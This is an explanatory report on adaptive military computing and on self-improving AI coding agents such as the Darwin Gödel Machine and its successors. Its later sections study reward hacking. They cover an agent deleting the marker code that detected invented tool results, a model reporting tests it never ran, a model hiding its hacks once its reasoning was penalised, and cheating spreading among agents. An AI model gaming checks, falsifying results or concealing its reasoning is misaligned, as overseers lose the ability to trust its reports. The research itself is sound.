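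The University of Massachusetts had planned the most ambitious demonstration with Honeywell and Carnegie Mellon University. A helicopter on a training flight would meet bad weather and switch to a software configuration that engineers had checked before take-off. It would then receive an urgent rescue request for which nobody had prepared a configuration. The on-board software would reassign computing resources, analyse the new arrangement as far as time allowed, and choose a safe configuration with the pilot's guidance. A ground station would keep looking for a better one during the flight. The team had trouble integrating the parts and showed four of its tools separately. Mandak and Stowell thought each tool worked as advertised, but the audience did not see the complete system adapt.

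The projects nearest to practical use had more modest aims. Northrop Grumman's team wanted to reconfigure aircraft electronics in flight, and cited technology already in use on the B-2 bomber. In the demonstration, its gauges checked whether the software complied with the engineers' model. A team from the University of California, Irvine, was designing gauges for an upgrade to the AWACS radar aircraft. Veridian's system replaced one terrain-mapping component with a more accurate one, but only after a user requested it through a web browser.

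Mandak and Stowell made these judgements early in the programme, based largely on a two-day event. They had planned a deeper study but could not get enough information about the projects' progress. But Mark Swinson, acting director of the DARPA office responsible, shared their doubts, telling them that "there needs to be some measurable results now" and that the programme's later funding was under review. Mandak and Stowell also reported a concern that some research groups were presenting their own earlier programs as new DASADA technology.

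### Hardware that changes with the data

In 2017, DARPA returned to reconfigurable hardware with its Software Defined Hardware program. The following year it selected teams from Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and several universities (Space Daily, *DARPA Selects Teams to Unleash Power of Specialized, Reconfigurable Computing Hardware*, 2018). The intended uses included intelligence, surveillance and predicting what supplies the forces would need.

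The armed forces wanted adaptive computers largely for economic reasons. A custom chip is very efficient at one type of calculation, but DARPA's *SDH* says it typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes many years to develop. The agency wanted reconfigurable systems to come within a factor of five of custom chips in calculations per unit of energy. It also wanted them to be 500 to 1,000 times better than conventional processors, with programming as easy as in the popular language Python.

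Changing the hardware while it runs can help because the best arrangement may depend on the data. For example, a search through a network of contacts may deal with a few people at one step and millions at the next. *CoSPARSE* (2021) describes a system for such problems that reselects its software and hardware configuration at each step. This made it at most twice as fast as the same system without reconfiguration. Compared with established software on a conventional Intel Xeon processor, it was up to 3.5 times as fast and 877 times as energy-efficient. Much of the energy saving probably comes from the specialised hardware, since reconfiguration had a limited effect on speed.

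The University of Michigan, one of the teams DARPA had selected, worked with a reconfigurable design called Transmuter. Its cores can share their fast memory or each keep a private portion, and they can work in parallel or pass data from one to the next. In *Improving Energy Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks on Multi core Architectures* (2022), a decision tree, a series of simple tests, selects one of these arrangements for each part of a neural network's work. In simulations, this made Transmuter 3.1 to 13.7 times as energy-efficient. Like PD-Swap, Transmuter switches by itself, but only between arrangements that people designed.

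DARPA lists the programme as complete but doesn't give its final results, so *Transmuter* is only a rough guide to how close the teams came. Across a varied set of calculations, *Transmuter* reports average energy efficiency 18.4 times that of a high-end conventional processor and within a factor of 9.3 of the best custom chips. The gap with custom chips is wider than DARPA's target of a factor of five. The gain over the conventional processor is far below the target of 500 times, but DARPA may have meant a slower baseline, since ordinary Python programs often use a processor much less efficiently than carefully tuned code.

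The programme also planned for systems to learn from earlier reconfigurations. According to *Design and Implementation of Knowledge Base for Runtime Management* (2022), systems were expected to keep records of past runs and reuse suitable configurations for similar new work. Such records could make later choices quicker or better, which is a small step towards recursive self-improvement, but they would not give the system any new way of searching for configurations.

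### Ambition and practical need

The programmes fell short of what DARPA asked for. It wanted revolutionary advances and got circuits that engineers compiled in advance and software that mostly reported on its own condition. José Munoz, who had managed Adaptive Computing Systems, announced a "report card" on it in Munoz (2003), *DARPA'S Adaptive Computing Systems Program*, and still saw a need for more work. In a later call, *Intent-Defined Adaptive Software (IDAS)*, DARPA again asked for software that could adapt automatically to radical changes in its requirements or computing environment.

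The hardware results look better from a user's point of view. A ship's crew gains space if one board can replace a cabinet of electronics, whether or not the board can redesign itself. SLAAC's figures come from demonstrations, so they show that the boards could meet such needs, but not that the forces went on to use them. The same case is harder to make for DASADA, because someone still has to repair the faults its gauges report.

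The armed forces also had a good reason to limit what their machines could change. A system with ten replaceable components and three versions of each has 59,049 possible combinations. Engineers can thoroughly test a few before a mission, but probably not all, and a bad combination could disable an aircraft in flight. DASADA's planners called unpredictable changes unacceptable in military software, even though they wanted the software to change while running. Having the machine choose from a short list of tested combinations is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the machine without a suitable response to situations the engineers did not foresee.

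Later projects tried to make adaptation easier to add and much faster. Charles River Analytics, a DARPA contractor, developed a method for making ordinary programs adaptive, and based its research on unmanned underwater vehicles that have to adjust quickly to new missions. According to Executive Gov, DARPA has also sought radio-receiver processors that can reconfigure themselves in 50 nanoseconds as signals change. SLAAC-1V needed 15 milliseconds, 300,000 times as long. At the speed DARPA now wants, nobody could approve each change as it happened, so engineers would have to decide beforehand which changes to allow.

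## How do today's AI agents rewrite their own code?

AI agents that rewrite their own code edit their scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around an LLM. Most then test the new version on programming tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known system of this kind, raised an agent's score on one benchmark from 20 to 50 per cent in this way. The LLM itself doesn't change, so a new scaffold can only make better use of the model's existing abilities. Later systems choose more carefully which agents to develop, let an agent edit the part of itself that proposes changes, or skip the tests. In some experiments, switching to a stronger model raised the score more than all the editing had.

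### What the earlier systems could change

Two earlier systems, ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) and STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer), differ mainly in which code they could change. In ADAS, an agent writes the code of other agents and can improve their designs, but it cannot change its own code. STOP can also edit its own improver, and it rates each version of the improver by the quality of the solutions that version produces.

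Gödel Agent uses a single system both to solve tasks and to modify itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it modifies itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory while it runs. SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent) edits all of its own Python code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent with the best benchmark results so far becomes the next editor. One of its sub-agents studies the earlier versions and proposes an improvement, and another writes the code.

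### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. Each SWE-bench task gives an agent a copy of a real Python project and a report of a fault or a missing feature. The agent edits the project, which may require changes to several files, and tests that it cannot see determine whether the edits solve the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a version from which people have removed the unsolvable tasks. Polyglot has 225 tasks in six programming languages, and most of the tasks involve writing one file from scratch. On both benchmarks, the score is the percentage of tasks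 that the agent solves.

The starting agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and two tools. One tool ran commands. The other displayed files and could change a file only by overwriting all of it. The DGM then repeated five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. A separate LLM, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the official tests and their results. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
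3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The DGM runs the child on ten benchmark tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, the top agents face another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a program, even if it scored lower than its parent. The DGM discards the others.

The parent therefore edits itself but doesn't diagnose its own faults. Zhang and colleagues used o1 for the diagnosis because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, but they saw no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't do it.

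The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor rises steeply as a approaches 50 per cent, and the second is larger for agents with fewer such children. The table applies the formula to an archive of three agents.

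| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 6.0% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 25.5% |

C has the best score, but the DGM is more likely to pick B because it has not built on B yet. Even A has a small chance of being picked. An agent with a poor score may contain a feature that becomes useful after a later change. The line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two drops in score.

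The agents can change any part of their own scaffold, but they cannot change the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, the tests, the instructions to o1, or the weights of either LLM.

### What the DGM gained

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. This roughly matched the score of the best open-source agent whose result the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. In a separate run on Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini did the tasks and Claude did the editing, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. On that benchmark, the best agent did far better than Aider, a coding agent that people had been developing against it for over a year.

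The changes were fairly ordinary. The agents changed the editing tool so that it could show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text without overwriting the whole file. They also learned to attempt a task several times, have an LLM choose the best attempt, and take earlier attempts into account.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000 in model fees. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench with Claude and $5 on Polyglot with o3-mini.

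Zhang and colleagues also tested weakened versions of the DGM to find out what its gains depended on. The Polyglot scores here are for a smaller set of tasks, on which the starting agent scored 14 per cent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
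| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the system still produced better coding agents, but they never took over the editing. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. The rest of the full DGM's gain, more than a third on each benchmark, came from letting improved agents make the later changes, which recursive self-improvement requires. Improved agents also seem to have made fewer edits that left new agents unable to edit code. In the full DGM, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still do so, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every edit.

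The difference is probably not just luck, since three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. But the full version cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench as the version with a fixed editor, and the better agents it found generally cost more per task than the starting agent. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computation on each task, for instance by making several attempts.

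Removing the archive did even more harm. If the newest agent is always the parent, a bad edit passes to every later agent, and the search can't return to an earlier version. SICA avoids this by always choosing the best agent as the parent, but it misses agents that would prove useful only later.

### The best agent may not have the best descendants

The DGM assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that it often fails. Some high-scoring agents had poor descendants, while some lower-scoring agents had descendants that improved much more.

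Their system, the HGM, judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have at the end of the search:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ]

U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The maximum is over a and all the descendants it will have by the end, and E is the average over the ways the search might go. Nobody can know this value during the search, so the HGM estimates it by pooling the test results so far:

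estimate(a) = tests passed by a and its descendants / tests taken by a and its descendants

Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has taken 20 tests.

| Agent | Passed by the agent | Passed by its first child | Passed by its second child | Clade total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

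The DGM's formula would make A about 2.7 times as likely as B to be the next parent. The HGM would usually pick B, because A's changes to itself have made things worse and B's have made them better. It draws a random number for each agent from a range around that agent's estimate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range narrows as the agent's clade takes more tests, so an agent with little evidence against it can still be picked.

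The estimate is an average over the clade, but the definition concerns the clade's best member. The HGM reduces this mismatch by giving more tests to agents that do well. If B's second child took another 40 tests and passed 26 of them, the estimate for B would rise to 59 of 100, closer to the child's 65 per cent.

The HGM also separates testing from editing. The DGM and SICA test each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the early ones. The HGM runs one agent on one task and then decides whether to test that agent again, test another, or create a new one.

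The scores that guided the earlier systems correlated with agents' long-term capacity for improvement at only 0.27 to 0.44, while the clade estimate correlated at 0.63 and 0.78. The difference in final results is less clear. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the HGM's best agent scored 56.7 per cent, compared with 53.3 and 50 per cent for the two earlier methods, a lead of two and four tasks. More impressively, the HGM needed less than half as many processor hours.

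Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with the true value of this measure could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. A real HGM only estimates the measure, so it has no such guarantee.

### An improver that can edit itself

The DGM relies on the fact that its tasks and its self-modification both involve coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The DGM also diagnoses failures using instructions that people wrote specifically for coding agents, and it cannot revise them.

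A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the tasks, and the meta agent, or improver, reads the results and can edit any part of the program, including itself. Jenny Zhang, who had also led the DGM work, and her colleagues kept the DGM's archive and tried the new design on tasks other than coding. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, it wrote the reward code for a simulated four-legged robot learning to move. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would raise the robot's body as high as possible.

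The table gives median scores from five runs of each method, on tasks that the systems had not used during evolution.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

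The starting agent scored 0 on paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use that format. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. Their main benefit was that people did not have to adapt the instructions by hand. In coding, their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, slightly below the DGM's score.

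The researchers then tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to new tasks. They took agents from the paper-review and robot runs and gave each meta agent 50 rounds to improve an agent that graded solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The meta agents could not change themselves during this test. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero and those from the hand-adapted DGM did little better, but those from the hyperagent runs achieved large gains. A further comparison showed that nearly all the benefit came from the meta agents, not the task agents transferred with them. The hyperagents had developed general methods, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking the performance of earlier versions.

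This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than the DGM's coding scores because it measures the improver separately. It fits the first condition in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, that an improver gets better at its job because of what it has retained. It cannot show the second, that the better improver helps produce its own next improvement, because the meta agents were frozen. In other runs, where self-modification continued, gains from one kind of task seemed to build on gains from another, but Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

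Some of the transfer may also have a less impressive explanation. The grading agent, like the paper-review agent, initially scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. A meta agent that had already dealt with this fault in paper review could have made a large gain just by recognising it again.

### Comparing failures

The DGM and HGM base each edit on one failed task. The failure may reveal a weakness in the agent, or it may reflect something peculiar to that task. The archive contains many other records that could help distinguish the two, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) uses them to guide the edits.

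A system called the MGM searches in the same way as the HGM but adds two kinds of comparison, neither of which requires new tests. An agent can examine its own work on two tasks and look for a fault that affected both. It can also take a task it failed and examine how an agent from another branch of the family tree approached it. If that agent succeeded, the failing agent tries to identify what the other did differently and adapt that to its own code.

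Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified model. Suppose that a scaffold has 100 features and each task depends on five of them. If an agent fails a task because of one faulty feature, there are five suspects, and a random guess is right one time in five. If it fails two tasks because of the same fault, the culprit must be among the features that both tasks need. On average there are

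1 + (5 − 1)²/(100 − 1) ≈ 1.16

of these, so the agent has very little left to guess. The calculation assumes that the two failures really do have a common cause. If they don't, the comparison may send the agent looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model with publicly available weights. With 200 single-task tests and 24 new agents, the MGM raised its score from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on a set of about 60 Polyglot tasks in 40 hours. The HGM reached 77.9 per cent with the same numbers of tests and new agents. The best MGM agent then solved 210 of the full set of 225 Polyglot tasks (93.3 per cent), so it must have done about as well on the tasks outside the smaller set.

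Both comparisons seem to have helped. The MGM scored 79.7 per cent without comparisons between tasks and 74.6 per cent without comparisons between agents. But the second score is about two tasks below the HGM's, even though that version of the MGM still had one more source of information. Differences of a few tasks are probably chance, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few repeated runs.

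The most useful habit the MGM's agents acquired was to treat tests and existing code as strict requirements. Before writing anything, they noted the exact names, values and error messages the solution had to produce, and they checked these again at the end. On other benchmarks the benefit was smaller. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the score from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks, and from 41.7 to 55 per cent on a version of SWE-bench with nine programming languages. The HGM's agent did much worse, losing 3.4 points on the first and gaining 1.6 on the second.

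### Evolving agents without running them on tasks

Running every new agent on benchmark tasks takes a lot of time and computation. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) presents ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), a method that skips this step and relies on the LLM's ability to read code and recognise a good change.

In each round, the agent examines its own source code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation. It implements each one in a separate, fresh copy of itself. Simple scripts then check that the seven programs run and still have the parts an agent needs. The LLM compares those that pass, looking for changes that complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, and writes a new version that combines the compatible ones. If this version passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the parent.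 In one round, ELITE combined a change that let the agent read a command's complete output with another that told it whether the command had succeeded.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, giving all three the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the same starting agent. The DGM and HGM used results from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. Each score is the average of three runs.

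| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task runs during evolution | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the DGM and HGM on SWE-bench Pro and did better on the benchmarks that none of the three had used, where the gains from the DGM and HGM hardly carried over. Selecting agents by their scores on a fixed set of tasks seems to favour changes that suit those tasks, even when no agent cheats on the tests. Ren and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a variant of ELITE that tested all seven children in each round and kept the best one. It scored higher than ELITE on SWE-bench Pro, at 91.7 per cent, but lower on the other two benchmarks, though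 they ran it only once.

In 2025 the DGM's improvements had carried over much better. The agent it evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, possibly because the weaker model of the time needed more help with basic tasks such as editing files, and better file editing is useful on any benchmark.

ELITE still has an evaluator, made up of the LLM's own judgement and scripts that check whether the code works. Without the scripts, the average score over the three benchmarks dropped to 52 per cent, below the starting agent's 62.7 per cent. But the scripts don't measure whether an agent has become more capable. After one run had finished, Ren and colleagues tested the successive versions of the agent. The first accepted change had raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60 to 81.7 per cent. Four more brought it to 86.7 per cent, though the score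 dropped twice along the way, which ELITE could not detect.

That pattern shows little sign of acceleration. If each change had made the agent much better at finding the next one, the later gains should have been larger, although points are also harder to gain once an agent solves most of the tasks.

### A better scaffold or a stronger model?

Several of these experiments put a different LLM into both the starting scaffold and the evolved one, so readers can compare the effects of the scaffold and the model. In the table, the first model did the tasks during evolution, and the second is its replacement.

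| Experiment | First model, starting scaffold | First model, evolved scaffold | Second model, starting scaffold | Second model, evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| DGM on Polyglot: o3-mini, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.2% | 30.7% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| MGM on SWE-bench: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.3% | 78.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |

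On SWE-bench, the DGM's new scaffold raised the score by 30 points with the old model and 40 with the new one, while switching to the new model without changing the scaffold added nothing. The starting scaffold must have been limiting both models. Its editing tool could only overwrite whole files, which is a serious handicap in a large software project.

On Polyglot, by contrast, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 21 points without any evolution, more than the 16.5 the DGM had gained. With the stronger model, the evolved scaffold added only 1.2 points. Most of what the DGM had found on Polyglot therefore seems to have compensated for weaknesses that the newer model did not have. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but 1.2 points on 225 tasks is only about three tasks.

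Later models have reduced the value of some of the early gains on SWE-bench too. When Ren and colleagues put DeepSeek-V4-Flash into the DGM's simple starting scaffold, it solved 64 per cent of their sample of SWE-bench Verified before any evolution. The DGM's best agent had reached 50 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two groups used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about 18 months of progress in models raised scores more than a two-week search for a better scaffold did.

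The choice of model also matters more than the search in the MGM experiments. Liu and colleagues repeated their SWE-bench run with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised for coding but weaker at general reasoning. Its score rose from 33.3 to 41.7 per cent, while Qwen3.6's rose from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, so nearly all of the final gap between the two models was there at the start. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-improvement depends on the ability to diagnose failures as well as to write code. This is plausible, but the gains of 8.4 and 10 points are too similar to show it.

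A strong model that already has a good scaffold can still benefit from a better one. Ren and colleagues applied ELITE to mini-swe-agent, a compact, human-designed agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The score rose from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, from 70 to 78 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72 to 78 per cent on Polyglot. These gains of 6 to 12 points are probably a better guide to what self-editing now offers than the 30 or 40 points gained in experiments that began with a bare scaffold or a weaker model.

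The agents in these experiments could not switch to a stronger model or improve the one they had. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version of the DGM could rewrite the script that trains its LLM. They did not try this, because training a model takes far more computation than editing the code around it.

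## What goes wrong when a system tests its own changes?

A system that tests its own changes keeps those that raise its score, whether or not they make it better. A change may score well by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test, and the system cannot distinguish this from a real gain. However good the system becomes at proposing changes, it can reliably keep only the improvements that its test can detect. Mistakes also carry forward, because each round starts from a program that includes the changes kept in earlier rounds.

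### Luck

Suppose a system tries 200 changes that make no difference. It solves half of all tasks with or without them, and it tests each change on 50 tasks. The mean score is 25, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5 tasks. The expected best of 200 such scores is 34.6 out of 50, or 69 per cent, which is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. A system that keeps the top-scoring change will therefore record a spurious gain of about 19 percentage points on average.

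A system can miss a real improvement because useless changes score higher by luck. If a 201st change raises the true success rate to 60 per cent, it has only about a one in twelve chance of outscoring all the useless ones.

Larger tests help, but slowly. With 200 tasks for each change, the tests take four times as long, the luckiest useless change will probably still score about 60 per cent, and the real improvement has roughly an even chance of coming top. Retesting only the changes that scored at least 60 per cent the first time takes fewer task runs. About 20 useless changes will have reached that score, and the real improvement will have reached it slightly more often than not. Testing each of these changes on 200 new tasks adds about 4,000 task runs to the original 10,000 and raises the chance of picking the real improvement to a little over 40 per cent.

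The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also ran its longest tests only on the most promising agents. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues required agents to score above 40 per cent in the shorter tests first, a threshold they chose after seeing how much scores varied in preliminary runs. Testing all 80 agents on 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000, more than four times as much as the whole run.

Choosing an agent for its high test score can make that score misleading, as their Polyglot results show. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search but only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the score of the starting agent, which was not chosen for its score, hardly changed. The best agent's higher score on the 50 tasks was probably partly luck, though some of its changes may also have suited those tasks in particular.

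### The agent that disabled a check

More testing does not help if a change can defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues found this when they tried to use the DGM to correct a fault in its own agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. These invented logs stayed in the text the model was working from, so it later treated them as evidence that its code worked, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system.

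The researchers had the agents' program add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could earn up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for using its tools and not imitating them.

In 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67, partly by detecting and removing invented results. Another got a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The check could then no longer detect invented results, and the model could keep inventing them.

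Zhang and colleagues discovered this by examining the agents' changes. The DGM's archive records these changes and each agent's parent, so they could trace the perfect score to the edit that produced it. If they had relied on the score alone, they would have chosen the agent that cheated over the one that didn't.

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" reports more cheating when the agents could see the scoring functions than when the functions were hidden. But even the hidden functions relied on markers written by code that the agents could edit, so part of the evaluator was still open to change. EURISKO had a similar weakness in the 1980s, when one of its heuristics recorded itself as the source of other heuristics' discoveries.

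### Penalties that hide cheating

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers another way to detect reward hacking. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in 2025, describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a more advanced model during training on coding tasks. With only a simple prompt, GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking, and much better than a monitor given only the model's actions and outputs.

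That method depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26 per cent, while terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent (Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026). Anyone monitoring only the words would have thought that cheating had fallen.

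The model did not mention 11.2 per cent of its hacks at the start and 36.4 per cent by the end. If the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, as the features associated with them did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the score, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about its hacks in the affected run. That run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

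Learning to cheat on tests may also affect a model's behaviour in other situations. Hubinger and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to fake agreement with its training goals, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. A self-modifying system built on such a model might damage its own tests as well as exploit them. Because the researchers told the model about ways to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would develop this way by itself.

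### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up cheating from other agents' work, with no change to its model's weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test by writing code to suit it.

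In the team experiments, the agents shared a record of one another's code. Code was automatically labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" if it didn't. The table combines results for gpt-5.6-luna from several experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
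| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| At least one accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The statement about acceptance had a large effect even without teammates. When Vaid gave the statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no statement.

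Models differed widely. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. In the first round afterwards, 11 per cent of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. The rate was 44 per cent among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest.

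Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, and some agents wrote that this was their reason. But the agents could also see, in the record, working code for passing a test that honest code could not pass, which helps explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Cheating would probably spread less easily in real tasks, which usually have an honest solution. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

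These results matter for self-improving agents because many such agents learn from an archive of earlier attempts. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, an agent that failed a task studies how another agent passed it. If the other agent passed by cheating, the failing agent could copy the cheat.

It is less clear how long the habit lasts. In one test, agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A system that passes on only short notes may therefore lose the habit, but one that saves the cheating code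 in its scaffold would keep it.

### Drift away from the original aim

A system can also move away from its builders' aim without breaking any rule. In *VISIONSI*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about pictures. Each agent combined a frozen model that takes in images and text with a scaffold of prompts and instructions. An optimisation program called GEPA revised the scaffold and kept revisions that produced more correct answers. The agents also drew boxes around the parts of the picture they identified as relevant, but the boxes did not count towards the score.

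GEPA raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across three models. When the researchers blurred the pictures, 3.8 points of the gain remained, so about half of it didn't depend on seeing the pictures clearly. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, gained 7.2 points on clear pictures and 7.1 under the heaviest blur.

Jin and colleagues use "evidence drift" to describe an agent's answers improving while it gets worse at pointing to the evidence for them. For example, when asked what a bus was made of, both the original and the revised agent answered "metal", but the original marked the bus as its evidence and the revised one drew its box around a bicycle. GEPA had added "metal" to the instructions as an example of an answer about materials, and the revised agent kept giving that answer however blurred the picture was.

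Their remedy, VISIONSI, gives credit for the boxes as well:

score = (A + w × overlap) / 2

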